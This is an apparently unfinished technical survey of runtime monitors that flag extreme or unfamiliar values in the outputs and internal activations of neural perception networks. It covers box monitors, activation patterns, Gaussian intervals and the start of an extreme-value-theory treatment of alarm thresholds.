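# Monitoring neural network outputs for extreme values in deployed perception systems

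## What is monitored, and what counts as an extreme value

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. For example, it might detect a cyclist, draw a box around the cyclist in the image, and estimate the distance as 14 metres. Self-driving cars, drones and experimental landing systems for aircraft use such networks because nobody knows how to write rules that pick a pedestrian out of raw pixels. The networks learn from examples instead, and they can fail both on scenes that the examples did not cover and on scenes that look ordinary.

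A runtime monitor runs alongside the network during operation and accepts or rejects each output. One family of monitors checks for extreme values, which are numbers in the output, or computed just before it, that lie outside or at the edge of the range the network produced during development. It is not obvious that such values are a good sign of failure.

### From sensor data to outputs

The form of the output depends on the task. A classifier gives a score for each class, a depth network gives a distance for each pixel, and an object detector gives a list of detections. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a small detector that finds runways in images taken during a landing approach. Each detection consists of a box, a class label and a confidence score, and the system drops detections with confidence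 below 0.695. Commercial systems produce more kinds of output. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's driverless-taxi software, whose perception component combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data over time. The component outputs objects, their meaning, and embeddings, which are long lists of numbers for later components to use.

Between sensor and output lies a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. In a classifier the last layer produces one logit per class, a raw score that can take any size. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to one:

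p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for car, truck and bus into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A monitor can therefore tell the two cases apart only if it reads the logits. If no development image gave a logit above 8, the second case is grounds for an alarm. The probabilities are also a weak guide to errors, because networks often give wrong answers a probability close to one. Softmax is only a way of normalizing scores, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out.

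### Where a monitor attaches

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they check the network's inputs, internal values or outputs. It covers only monitors that leave the network unchanged. These require no retraining and preserve any certification the network already has.

Input monitors check the image for problems such as noise or abnormal brightness before the network processes it. They detect obvious anomalies well but often miss subtle ones. They are easier to engineer because they are independent of the network, but for the same reason they don't account for its particular weaknesses. Even two networks trained on the same data can react differently to the same new image.

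Internal monitors compare activations with a record from development. For example, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, store the range of values that each unit in a hidden layer took during training. Activations carry a lot of information about how the network interprets an image, but there can be very many of them, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidance on which layer to read. Output monitors are simpler and can work without access to the network's internals. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, they are limited because networks tend to make confident errors in unfamiliar scenes. In the survey's chart of methods against safety concerns, internal monitoring has the most marks on every concern, but the chart is based on a count of what publications address, so it is weak evidence about which kind of monitor works best.

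Logits, the last values computed before the output, could be classed as either internal features or outputs. Dario and colleagues class them as internal features. They also note that an abnormal value in the network or its output may come from a strange image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and that the value alone is not enough to tell which.

### Corner cases

Engineers worry most about corner cases, which are rare or unusual inputs on which a perception network is likely to fail with serious consequences. Definitions vary. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) adopts the wording "a non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location" and sorts such cases into five levels, roughly from easiest to hardest to detect.

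| Level | What is out of the ordinary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image itself, as a whole or in spots | Glare from a setting sun; a leaf on the windshield |
| Domain | The general look or conventions of the place | Heavy snow; traffic on the left after the Channel Tunnel |
| Object | A single thing | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | Familiar things in odd places or numbers | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration |
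| Scenario | The course of events over several images | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

A monitor that judges one image at a time lacks the data to recognize scenario-level cases. Breitenstein and colleagues divide these cases by familiarity and danger, which vary separately. For example, overtaking a cyclist is familiar but risky, while an open railway crossing that the training data never contained is unfamiliar but safe to cross. A monitor that responds only to unfamiliarity would flag the crossing but not the overtaking.

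Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick (2024), in *Corner cases in machine learning processes*, put relevance into a formula. An input x is a corner case if

min_ŷ ∫ w(x, y, c) · l(y, ŷ) · p(y | x) dy > τ

This condition means that even the best available answer has a high expected loss. Here y is the truth, ŷ is the answer given, l is the loss for answering ŷ when the truth is y, and p(y | x) is the probability that y is the truth given the input x. The weight w expresses how much the case matters in context c (for example, the distance to the object), and τ is a cut-off that the engineer chooses.

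In an invented example, a dark shape has a 10% chance of being a person, and a wrong answer has a loss of 1 before weighting. Directly ahead of the car, a person has a weight of 50 and an empty road a weight of 1. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 50 = 5 for answering "nobody" and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for answering "person". If the shape is far off and a person there has a weight of only 0.5, the expected loss for answering "nobody" falls to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The two images are equally ambiguous, but with τ at 0.5 only the near shape is a corner case, because its lowest expected loss, 0.9, is above τ.

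The definition is hard to use in a moving vehicle because nobody knows p(y | x) there and, as Heidecker and colleagues concede, approximating it is error-prone. Taken literally, it also scores the best possible answer rather than the deployed network's answer, so a perfectly clear image that the network gets badly wrong would not qualify.

Some engineers distinguish edge cases from corner cases. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder et al., 2024) describes this usage, in which an edge case has one parameter at an extreme, such as very low visibility, while a corner case combines individually normal conditions, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking. Most of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably, but the distinction still matters for monitoring because a monitor that checks each quantity against its own limit is suited to detecting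 one extreme parameter and may well miss a bad combination of normal ones.

### Unusual inputs, unusual outputs and wrong outputs

Unusual inputs, unusual outputs and wrong outputs are distinct but easy to confuse. Snow piled along a street is an unusual input for a network trained on summer images, yet the network may still find every car. A lorry carrying a wind-turbine blade may produce an unusual output, a box longer than any in the development data, and that box may be exactly right. Heidecker and colleagues give an example of a wrong output, in which a detector reports a person printed on the side of a taxi as a real one. That detection need not be extreme, since person-sized boxes at the edge of the road are among the most common outputs of a detector.

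A monitor can reject a wrong output, accept a wrong output (a miss), reject a correct output (a false alarm), or accept a correct output. Researchers often call a false alarm a "false positive", which is confusing because the term also refers to a detector drawing a box around an object that isn't there.

Dario and colleagues tested a monitor that checks the runway detector's logits against ranges recorded on correct detections. Their proportions, converted to approximate counts for the 2,212 test images, look like this:

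| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 88 | 358 (misses) |
| Network correct | 146 (false alarms) | 1,620 |

Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects, here 88 of 446, or about 20%. Precision is the share of its rejections that are wrong outputs, here 88 of 234, or about 38%. Rejecting 234 images at random would give a recall of about 11% and a precision of about 20%, so the monitor does nearly twice as well as chance but still misses four errors in five. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 80%, higher than this monitor's 77%.

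The result also depends on what counts as an error. In this experiment, an image counted as wrong if the network missed even one runway or reported one that wasn't there. A box had to overlap the true one by 70% (the shared area divided by the combined area) rather than the usual 50%, so some of the 446 errors may be runways that the network found but boxed loosely. Recall and precision count these the same as any other error, although the consequences of an error in a vehicle range from none to a collision.

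The value of an alarm depends on how the system responds. The simplest response is to discard the output, which helps if the detected obstacle was a phantom but is harmful if it was a real pedestrian. Ferreira and colleagues describe less drastic responses, such as recomputing the result from a backup sensor, or falling back from "car" or "truck" to "vehicle" when the network cannot tell which it is. A vehicle can also slow down or brake. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, use the alarm to trigger a handover to a less capable but safer system, a human operator or a fail-safe mode. None of these responses is safe in every situation. Emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway, and a human may need more time to take over than the situation allows.

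In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) describe a series of escalating responses, and they have tried their monitors on real vehicles. Several perception networks run in parallel, and the system merges their results, leaving out any network whose results differ too much from the rest. If the scene contains objects foreign to the training data, the vehicle switches to a detector without machine learning, which groups lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The next responses are a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop, and involving a remote operator.

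### Three meanings of "extreme"

In the simplest sense, an extreme value is one below the smallest or above the largest value seen during development. Henzinger and colleagues define their boxes this way. This definition requires no assumption about probabilities, and its limits depend entirely on the data that happened to be collected.

"Extreme" can also mean improbable under a fitted distribution. Besides their logit monitor, Dario and colleagues built one for input images that measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fit a distribution to each property over the training images and set the limits at a quantile such as 1%, so some ordinary training images fall outside them. Extreme value theory, which models the largest and smallest values of a random quantity, refines this approach for the far tail.

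An early precursor is Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which measured how novel an input was compared with the training data and related that novelty to the reliability of the network's output, with an application to oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) describes Bishop's rule as a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood, which rejects inputs that are too improbable under a model of the training data. The same paper cautions that the early success may have been coincidence, or may have depended on Bishop's model having only a few input features, far fewer than the millions of pixels in a camera image.

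Finally, a value can be extreme because it is close to causing harm. The monitor in *EvoEye* (2026) maps the current driving context to a collision-risk score between 0 and 1. Aslam and colleagues base the tolerances for disagreement between their networks on a hazard analysis of the vehicle. These limits don't depend directly on how often a value occurred in development.

A value can be extreme in one of the three senses but not the others. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and during development its estimates ranged from 2 to 180 metres, with one in a thousand above 150. An estimate of 190 metres is outside the range but probably harmless. An estimate of 160 metres is inside the range but improbable. An estimate of 8 metres is within the range and common, because cars queue at that distance every day, but it is dangerous at 100 kilometres an hour, when a car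 covers 8 metres in less than a third of a second. A monitor needs the car's speed to detect that danger, and the perception network's output may not include it.

Engineers and researchers disagree about where the limit should come from. Some would use the range observed in development, because nobody has evidence of how the network behaves beyond it. Statisticians reply that the largest value in a sample is partly luck, and would instead fit a model to the tail and set the limit to give a chosen alarm rate. Others, closer to traditional safety engineering, base limits on what objects can physically do and how near the vehicle is to a collision. Some researchers, including Ferreira and colleagues, would judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it catches, however its limit was set.

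## The case for treating the range seen in development as the limit

The simplest limit for a monitor is the edge of the range that developers have observed. The argument for this limit starts from the fact that nobody supplies the right answer on the road. Engineers therefore can't count the network's mistakes there as they can during development, when they know what each image shows. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists this among the difficulties peculiar to perception, because a monitor for ordinary software can often read the true state of the system, while a perception monitor has to rely on indirect signs. One such sign is whether the network's internal values resemble any that the developers have seen.

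Suppose a unit near the output gave values between 0 and 7 on every development image, and today it gives 11. The later layers only multiply, add and cut off negative values, so they will compute an answer from 11 just as they would from 6. But the developers' test results cover values no higher than 7. An alarm at 11 means only that the test results don't cover this case, not that the output is wrong. An engineer can defend the alarm on that basis without knowing what the system will encounter on the road.

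The check takes two comparisons per unit, and anyone who reads the log can see which unit left which interval. It also needs no assumption about how the values are distributed, which Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, think matters for certification. The test data for automated driving will very likely differ from what the car encounters in service, so any probability estimated from them is hard to certify. When a value falls outside its interval, the statement "no training image produced this" is true whatever the car encounters, although a new value will sometimes pass the old maximum by chance.

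### How a box monitor works

Henzinger and colleagues build their monitor after training, without changing the network. They pick a layer close to the output, assuming that its values are similar for images of the same class and differ between classes. They then run every training image through the network and, for each one it classifies correctly, record the layer's activation vector, one number per unit, under the image's class. They drop misclassified images because this reduced misses in their experiments.

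Next they sort each class's vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around k centres. Lorries seen from the front and lorries seen from the side may produce different activations, and a single box around both groups would also enclose the space between them. Henzinger and colleagues keep adding clusters until the fit, measured by the squared distances to the centres, improves by less than a set proportion τ.

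For each cluster, the monitor stores the smallest and largest value of each unit. With two units, these four numbers describe a rectangle, and with d units, the 2d numbers describe a d-dimensional box. The storage for a box doesn't grow with the number of training images.

In operation, the monitor looks up the boxes for the class the network has predicted and checks whether the new vector lies inside at least one of them. It accepts the output if so and rejects it otherwise. A monitor that covers several layers accepts the output only if the vector from every layer passes.

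Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two units in the monitored layer. Five training images of one class give the vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39). With a single cluster, the box is [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39], which runs from the smallest to the largest value seen for each unit. If a new image that the network assigns to this class gives (0.03, 0.35), the monitor accepts the output because both values are in range, although no training image gave exactly this vector. If another gives (0.03, 0.42), the monitor rejects the output because 0.42 is above 0.39.

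A third new image gives (0.4, 0.5). That vector lies in the box of the example's other class, [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51], so the monitor would accept it if the network had predicted that class. It is rejected here because a box monitor compares the values with the box of the predicted class, even if the same values have occurred before for another class.

Many systems already have a simpler monitor, which rejects an output if the softmax probability of the winning class is below some threshold α. This is a special case of the box monitor, applied to the output layer. Each class has one box, which limits that class's own probability to between α and 1 and leaves the others unrestricted. An output is therefore inside the winning class's box exactly when that class's probability is at least α. However, an engineer picks α rather than computing it from data.

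A softmax threshold has no effective upper limit, so it can never reject an output for being too confident. In a demonstration in the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, networks for recognizing handwritten digits classified 10,000 pictures of clothing and gave about 4,000 of them a probability of at least 0.95 of being a particular digit.

### Tests with classes that the network never learned

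Henzinger and colleagues obtained unfamiliar images by training each network on only the first k classes of a dataset and then testing it on all of them. They varied k from 2 to one less than the number of classes. The network always misclassifies an image from a missing class, because that class is not among its options. They used four datasets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). For comparison, they tried softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, which did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes.

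One variant also widened the boxes using the test images of the known classes. False alarms then disappeared, because a box monitor accepts every image used to build it. The more informative result is that detection of unfamiliar classes often barely changed. The boxes could grow to include more familiar images without including many unfamiliar ones.

Developers can also enlarge the boxes by a fixed proportion. For handwritten digits with five known and five unknown classes, Henzinger and colleagues found that 0.09 was the smallest factor that removed every false alarm. They read this factor off the same test images on which they report the result, so it is a best case, whereas a developer would have to choose the factor before deployment. In the two-unit example, enlarging by 9% would stretch the interval from 0.27–0.39 to about 0.265–0.395, which still excludes the value of 0.42. The traffic-sign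 classes had fewer than 1,000 training images each, too few for the boxes to stabilize, so Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters and enlarged every box by 10%.

The monitor is fast. On a four-core laptop, it took about 0.2 milliseconds per digit image (2.1 seconds for 10,000) and 0.7 milliseconds per traffic sign (9.2 seconds for 12,630). A camera that delivers ten images a second leaves 100 milliseconds for each. These networks are small, with 40 or 84 units in the last hidden layer, but the monitor's computation grows only in proportion to the number of units. Building the digit monitor took under three minutes, nearly all of it for clustering. Tighter shapes were not worth the extra computation. An "octagon", which adds diagonal limits for every pair of units, took 121 seconds where boxes took 2, and boxes on four layers caught more and raised fewer false alarms.

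In this test design, most wrong outputs come from classes that the network was never trained on, whereas a detector in a car will also miss pedestrians and cars, even though its training data contains many thousands of examples of them.

### Patterns of active and inactive units

The activation-pattern monitor of Cheng and colleagues came slightly earlier and provides more information about errors on known classes. Most vision networks contain rectified linear units (ReLU), which replace negative values with zero. Each unit is therefore either on (above zero) or off, and the state of a layer is a string of ones and zeros. For each class, the monitor stores every string that a correctly classified training image produced. In operation, it rejects any output whose string is not among those stored for the predicted class.

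New images often produce a string that differs slightly from every stored one. The developers therefore choose a maximum Hamming distance γ, and the monitor accepts any string that differs from a stored one in at most γ places. If the stored string is 001 and γ is 1, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. The monitor stores the accepted strings in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure in which looking up a string takes time proportional to the number of units. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units, so for larger layers Cheng and colleagues monitor only the units that most influence the class's score.

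An on/off pattern contains no magnitudes. A unit that never exceeded 7 in development and now gives 70 counts as "on" in both cases, so this monitor can't detect an extreme value as such. It can, however, detect a new combination of individually ordinary states.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a digit classifier with 40 monitored units, which got 1.19% of the validation images wrong. They report how often the monitor raised an alarm and what share of the alarms were errors. The share of errors caught follows by arithmetic. At setting 0 the alarm rate was 7.66% and 10.70% of alarms were errors, so alarms on errors made up 0.82% of all images, which is 69% of 1.19%. For 10,000 images with 119 errors, the three settings compare as follows:

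| Distance setting γ | Alarms | Errors among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 10.7% | about 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 21.9% | about 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 31.7% | about 16% |

Cheng and colleagues point out that at setting 2 the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4% of images, and that almost a third of its alarms are real errors. But it also misses 100 of the 119 errors. At setting 0 it catches most of them, but raises 684 false alarms. They choose γ by increasing it until an alarm is likely to coincide with an error. That rule is based only on precision, so it favours the settings that miss the most errors. On traffic signs, where they monitored only the stop-sign class and a quarter of the layer's 84 units, precision rose from 10.1% at setting 0 to 54.5% at setting 3.

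Even so, 69% recall at setting 0 is a good result for a monitor built without any examples of errors. Its main practical drawback was the time and memory it needed. When Henzinger and colleagues ran the pattern monitor on one layer of a digit network, it took 17 seconds to process 10,000 images, while boxes on four layers took 2 seconds. On a layer of 84 units, it used up the laptop's 8 gigabytes of memory. Later versions store the strings as plain arrays and compare them in parallel on graphics processors.

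### What a warning proves, and what silence proves

Cheng and colleagues say such monitors provide a "sure guarantee" rather than a probable one, and it holds in any environment. If a box monitor rejects an output, none of the images used to build the predicted class's boxes produced the vector of activations behind it, because every vector those images produced lies in one of the boxes.

The guarantee does not cover whether an output is right. Nine in ten of the outputs that the pattern monitor rejected at setting 0 were right. With several clusters, the monitor can reject a vector even when every unit is within its overall range, because the vector may lie in the gap between two boxes. The absence of a rejection is not evidence that the output is right either, because a box contains infinitely many vectors, the training images produced only finitely many of them, and wrong outputs can fall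 among the rest.

Henzinger and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, if no further image of a known class could enlarge the boxes, an input that triggers a warning cannot belong to the predicted class. No finite dataset can show that the boxes have reached this state. The result is more useful for diagnosing false alarms. Each false alarm is a sign that the developers' training data is incomplete, and extending the boxes to cover the image prevents that alarm in future.

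Engineers can make silence mean more by combining the monitor with formal verification, that is, with a program that proves a property for every input in a given set. The 2023 tutorial describes how. Such programs can't cope with all possible camera images, but they can often handle the last few layers on their own. The engineers record the range of each unit at some layer l, add a small buffer δ at both ends, and ask the program whether any vector in the resulting box leads to an output in a set S of dangerous outputs:

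does some v in [m₁, M₁] × … × [m_d, M_d] give f_L(… f_{l+1}(v)) in S?

Here m_i and M_i are the buffered minimum and maximum of unit i, and f_{l+1} to f_L are the remaining layers. If the program proves that no such v exists, the output can't be in S as long as the monitor raises no alarm. For instance, S might contain all steering commands above 30 degrees. The proof assumes that the values stay in the box, and the monitor checks that assumption on every image.

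I think this is the best argument for the observed range, because the limit then marks the region that a proof covers. That still doesn't show that the output is right for the scene. A command of 10 degrees to the left is outside S even if the road bends to the right.

### False alarms from small changes

The first serious objection, raised by one of the inventors of these monitors, is that they give false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes monitors on a vehicle on a laboratory race track, where a network turned camera images into waypoints to steer by. Slight changes in daylight pushed values out of the recorded range, although nothing unusual was happening. Widening the range with validation data did not solve the problem. Cheng gives 1% as an example of an unacceptable false alarm rate. At ten images a second, that would mean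 one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

Cheng's remedy records, for each training image, the range of values the unit could take if the image changed a little. The developers choose a bound Δ and the layer where the change enters, which can be the image itself. They calculate the smallest and largest values each monitored unit could reach if every number at that layer moved by up to Δ. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, and a training image gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. An ordinary box monitor records 0.6. With Δ = 0.1, a can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.3 and 0.5, so the robust monitor records the interval from 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives limits that are certain to include every value the unit could reach under such changes, though they may be wider than necessary.

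This guarantee is stronger than the original. If the monitor raises an alarm, no training image produced values at the chosen layer that were all within Δ of the new image's values. On the race track, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten images a second, that is an average of one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16.

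The proof covers only changes that are small in every number. That includes a slight dimming but not moving the camera by one pixel, which greatly changes the pixels along the edges of objects. The developers also can't simply raise Δ to be safe. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms raised hardly any warnings.

### Empty corners

A more fundamental objection is that a box accepts large regions that contain no data. If evidence exists only where there are data, as the argument for the observed range assumes, a monitor should reject those regions too. In the two-unit example, no training image combined a first value near 0.04 with a second value near 0.39, but the monitor accepts (0.04, 0.39).

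*Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls a corner of a box unsupported if no training image has a vector in it. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so the box for a layer of 40 units has about 1.1 trillion. The 60,000 training images of the digit dataset can occupy at most 60,000 of them. The developers have therefore seen the range of every unit, but almost none of the ways extreme values can combine.

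Cheng, Wu and their co-workers picked 1,000 unsupported corners far from any training image, drew ten vectors from each and passed them through the remaining layers. The network classified many of these vectors as digits with high confidence. They then retrained only the layers after the monitored one, so that the network would assign each digit a probability of about 0.1 for vectors from these corners. The boxes stayed valid because the earlier layers did not change. Accuracy on test images went from 98.8% to 98.84%. After this retraining, an image that lands in one of these corners still passes the box monitor, but the network classifies it with low confidence.

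It is unclear how often real images land there. The same researchers deliberately altered images to produce a picture of a 1 that fell into a chosen corner and that the network classified as a 4. Such images were hard to find when the corners were narrow, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, and 1,000 corners are a tiny sample of a trillion.

Smaller clusters leave less empty space, but each box is then based on fewer images, so its edges depend more on chance. *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) replaces the minimum and maximum with an interval for each unit and class that covers values within two standard deviations of the mean. If the values follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), the interval contains about 95% of them. An ordinary image will often have a few units outside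 their intervals, since with 40 independent units only about 13% of images would have all of them inside. The monitor therefore counts the units that are inside and raises an alarm if the count is too low.

This excludes many of the empty corners of the min–max box, because a vector in a corner has all its units at their extremes, and most of those values will be more than two standard deviations from the mean. But the monitor loses its exact guarantee, since it can now reject images from its own training data. It also assumes that each unit's values follow a bell curve, and Hashemi and colleagues' plots show that this fits some units better than others. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 75% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean.

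On the test design of Henzinger and colleagues, with false alarms at a similar level, the Gaussian monitor did about as well as boxes or better, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. In a 2024 follow-up, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, fitted the intervals to each cluster separately. They also changed the question from whether an image was unfamiliar to whether the output was wrong. They set each monitor to accept 90% of correct outputs, and it then caught these shares of the errors on ordinary test images:

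| Monitor | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian intervals for each of three clusters | 21.7% | 49.9% |
| Gaussian intervals without clusters, same layer | 5.2% | 21.7% |
| Gaussian intervals as in the 2021 design | 10.8% | 41.1% |

Rejecting outputs at random would catch about 10% of errors. On CIFAR-10 the 2021 design was no better than chance, and the version without clusters was worse, which suggests that many errors produce values nearer the middle of the range than correct outputs do. With clusters the monitor did about twice as well as chance. The results also depended heavily on whether the monitor read the layer before or after the ReLU step, which sets all negative values to zero. The best monitor that read the same layer after this step caught only 1.6% of the errors.

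### Object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, so the monitor can look up the boxes for that answer. But a street scene may contain dozens of objects of several classes, and a pedestrian in one corner affects only a few of the units. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, therefore gave each unit a single Gaussian interval for all street scenes, regardless of class. They monitored PolyYolo, a detector trained on the Cityscapes street images, and computed the intervals from 500 training images. They used another 100 images to measure how many units normally fall outside their intervals, and the monitor raised an alarm if a new image had more units outside than about 95% of those 100 images.

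The monitor on the last hidden layer raised 3 false alarms on 100 new Cityscapes images. It flagged 91 of 100 images with medium random noise and all 100 with strong noise. With weak noise it flagged only 7, although PolyYolo was already missing many objects, mostly smaller ones. It also flagged all 100 images from KITTI, another dataset of German street scenes, and all 100 from an Audi dataset. Hashemi and colleagues count these alarms as correct because the images come from elsewhere, but they do not report whether PolyYolo made more mistakes on them. A monitor that rejects every image from a different camera on similar streets would be useless in a car whose supplier changes the camera.

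This monitor also assesses the image as a whole, so it does not show which detection is doubtful. The logit ranges that Dario and colleagues recorded for their runway detector are closer to a min–max check on individual detections, but they missed four in five errors. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) applies the idea to a detector's bounding boxes, with limits on position and size taken from the training labels.

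### Boxes in 2025 and 2026

Box monitors have since spread beyond perception. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) uses them to filter questions to language models fine-tuned for a particular subject. It builds boxes around the internal vectors of the fine-tuning questions and widens each side in proportion to the standard deviation in that direction, until the monitor accepts 95% of a separate set of familiar questions. Rejecting the other 5% may be acceptable in a chat service, but in a car that processes ten images a second, the same rate would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average.

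For images, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score, which distinguishes a small excess from a large one. One version counts how many values lie outside the box, and another adds up how far outside they lie. In the two-unit example, (0.03, 0.42) has a count of 1 and a distance of 0.03, while (0.4, 0.5) has a count of 2 and a distance of 0.36 + 0.11 = 0.47. With several boxes, the lowest score applies.

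They also extend the boxes to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image. Limits for each position would set off alarms whenever an object moved, so they record each filter's smallest and largest values across the image and the fraction of positions where its value is above zero. To avoid clustering in thousands of dimensions, they cluster the images by these fractions alone, then build the boxes from all the recorded values.

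Yahiaoui and colleagues measure success by the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. For a CIFAR-10 network and plainly different images, such as house numbers or textures, monitoring convolutional layers as well raised this from 92.5% to 94.5%. For a network with 100 classes, it rose from 83.5% to 88.0% on plainly different images but fell from 79.6% to 77.5% on similar ones. Monitoring more values helps detect a strange scene but can make it harder to detect an unfamiliar object in a normal scene, which is often the more worrying case on a road.

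In the CIFAR-10 test with plainly different images, the fraction of active positions alone gave 95.8%, against 93.3% for the largest value, so how widely a filter responded was more informative than how strongly. Before building the boxes, Yahiaoui and colleagues also divide the values in each group, except the fractions, by the group's overall size, so doubling all of those values does not change the monitor's result. The newest box monitor therefore largely checks the proportions between values, and much less whether they are large.

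A score also needs a cut-off. With the original box, the cut-off was the observed range. If the monitor instead counts how many of several hundred values lie outside the range, somebody has to decide how many are too many, because the minimum and maximum of the training data don't determine that number.

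## The case for fitting a statistical model to the tail

To set the cut-off statistically, engineers first decide how often they can tolerate a false alarm, for example once in ten million images. They then calculate the value that correct outputs exceed at that rate. This value may lie beyond everything in the development data, so they need a model of the tail, the thinly populated end of the distribution.

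### The largest value depends on the amount of data

If N values of a unit are independent draws from one continuous distribution, another independent draw from that distribution has probability 1/(N + 1) of exceeding them all, because each of the N + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, make this point about the largest error in a test set, which a later error may well exceed.

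An ordinary new image is unlikely to cross any single limit, but a box has many limits. The handwritten-digit dataset has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so the chance of crossing a given limit is about 1 in 6,001. A monitor with one box per digit and 40 units checks each image against 80 limits, so an ordinary new image crosses an average of 80/6,001, or about 0.013, limits. Up to 1.3% of ordinary images would therefore cause a false alarm, more than the 1% that Cheng gave as an example of an unacceptable rate. The share is lower if the same images tend to cross several limits at once.

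The observed maximum also tends to be too low. *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) gives the example of values drawn uniformly between 0 and an upper end θ, where the largest of n values averages θ × n/(n + 1). If θ is 10, the largest of four values averages 8 and the largest of 99 averages 9.9. When the values have no upper end, the maximum keeps growing with more data, so two teams that test the same network on the same roads would set different limits if one drove ten times as far.

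A single limit set at the maximum of 100,000 independent values has an expected false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, which we can know without modeling the tail. At ten images a second, that is about one false alarm every 2.8 hours of driving. A rate of 1 in 10 million would mean about one every 12 days of continuous driving, but using the observed maximum to achieve it would take 10 million independent values. Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate that limit from the 100,000 values.

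### Two limit theorems

Extreme value theory began with Leonard Tippett's work at the British Cotton Industry Research Association, where he observed that the strength of a thread depended on its weakest fibres. He and the statistician R. A. Fisher then derived three limiting distributions for the extremes of independent values (Sagar, Subhash and colleagues, 2024, *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks*).

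Their theorem concerns block maxima. Developers divide the values into equal blocks, such as one for each hour of driving, and keep only the largest value in each. As the blocks get longer, the maxima, once shifted and rescaled, can settle into only one family of distributions, the generalized extreme value family:

G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

The number ξ (xi) describes the shape of the tail, and the three distributions correspond to negative, zero and positive ξ. The original values can have almost any common distribution, much as averages tend towards a bell curve whatever the distribution of the individual values. *EAGLE* (2026), which covers industrial defect detection, credits Fisher and Tippett with the result and Gnedenko with later stating it formally.

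Block maxima waste data, because an hour with three very large values contributes only one of them. The other theorem, named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, uses every value above a high limit u. Under mild conditions, the amounts by which values exceed u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The left side is the probability that a value exceeds x, given that it exceeds u. The scale σ measures the typical size of the excesses over u, and ξ is the same shape number as before. If ξ is negative, no value can be larger than u + σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ), so each further step of size σ divides the probability by about 2.7. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. Each further step then divides the probability by a smaller and smaller factor, and very large values remain possible.

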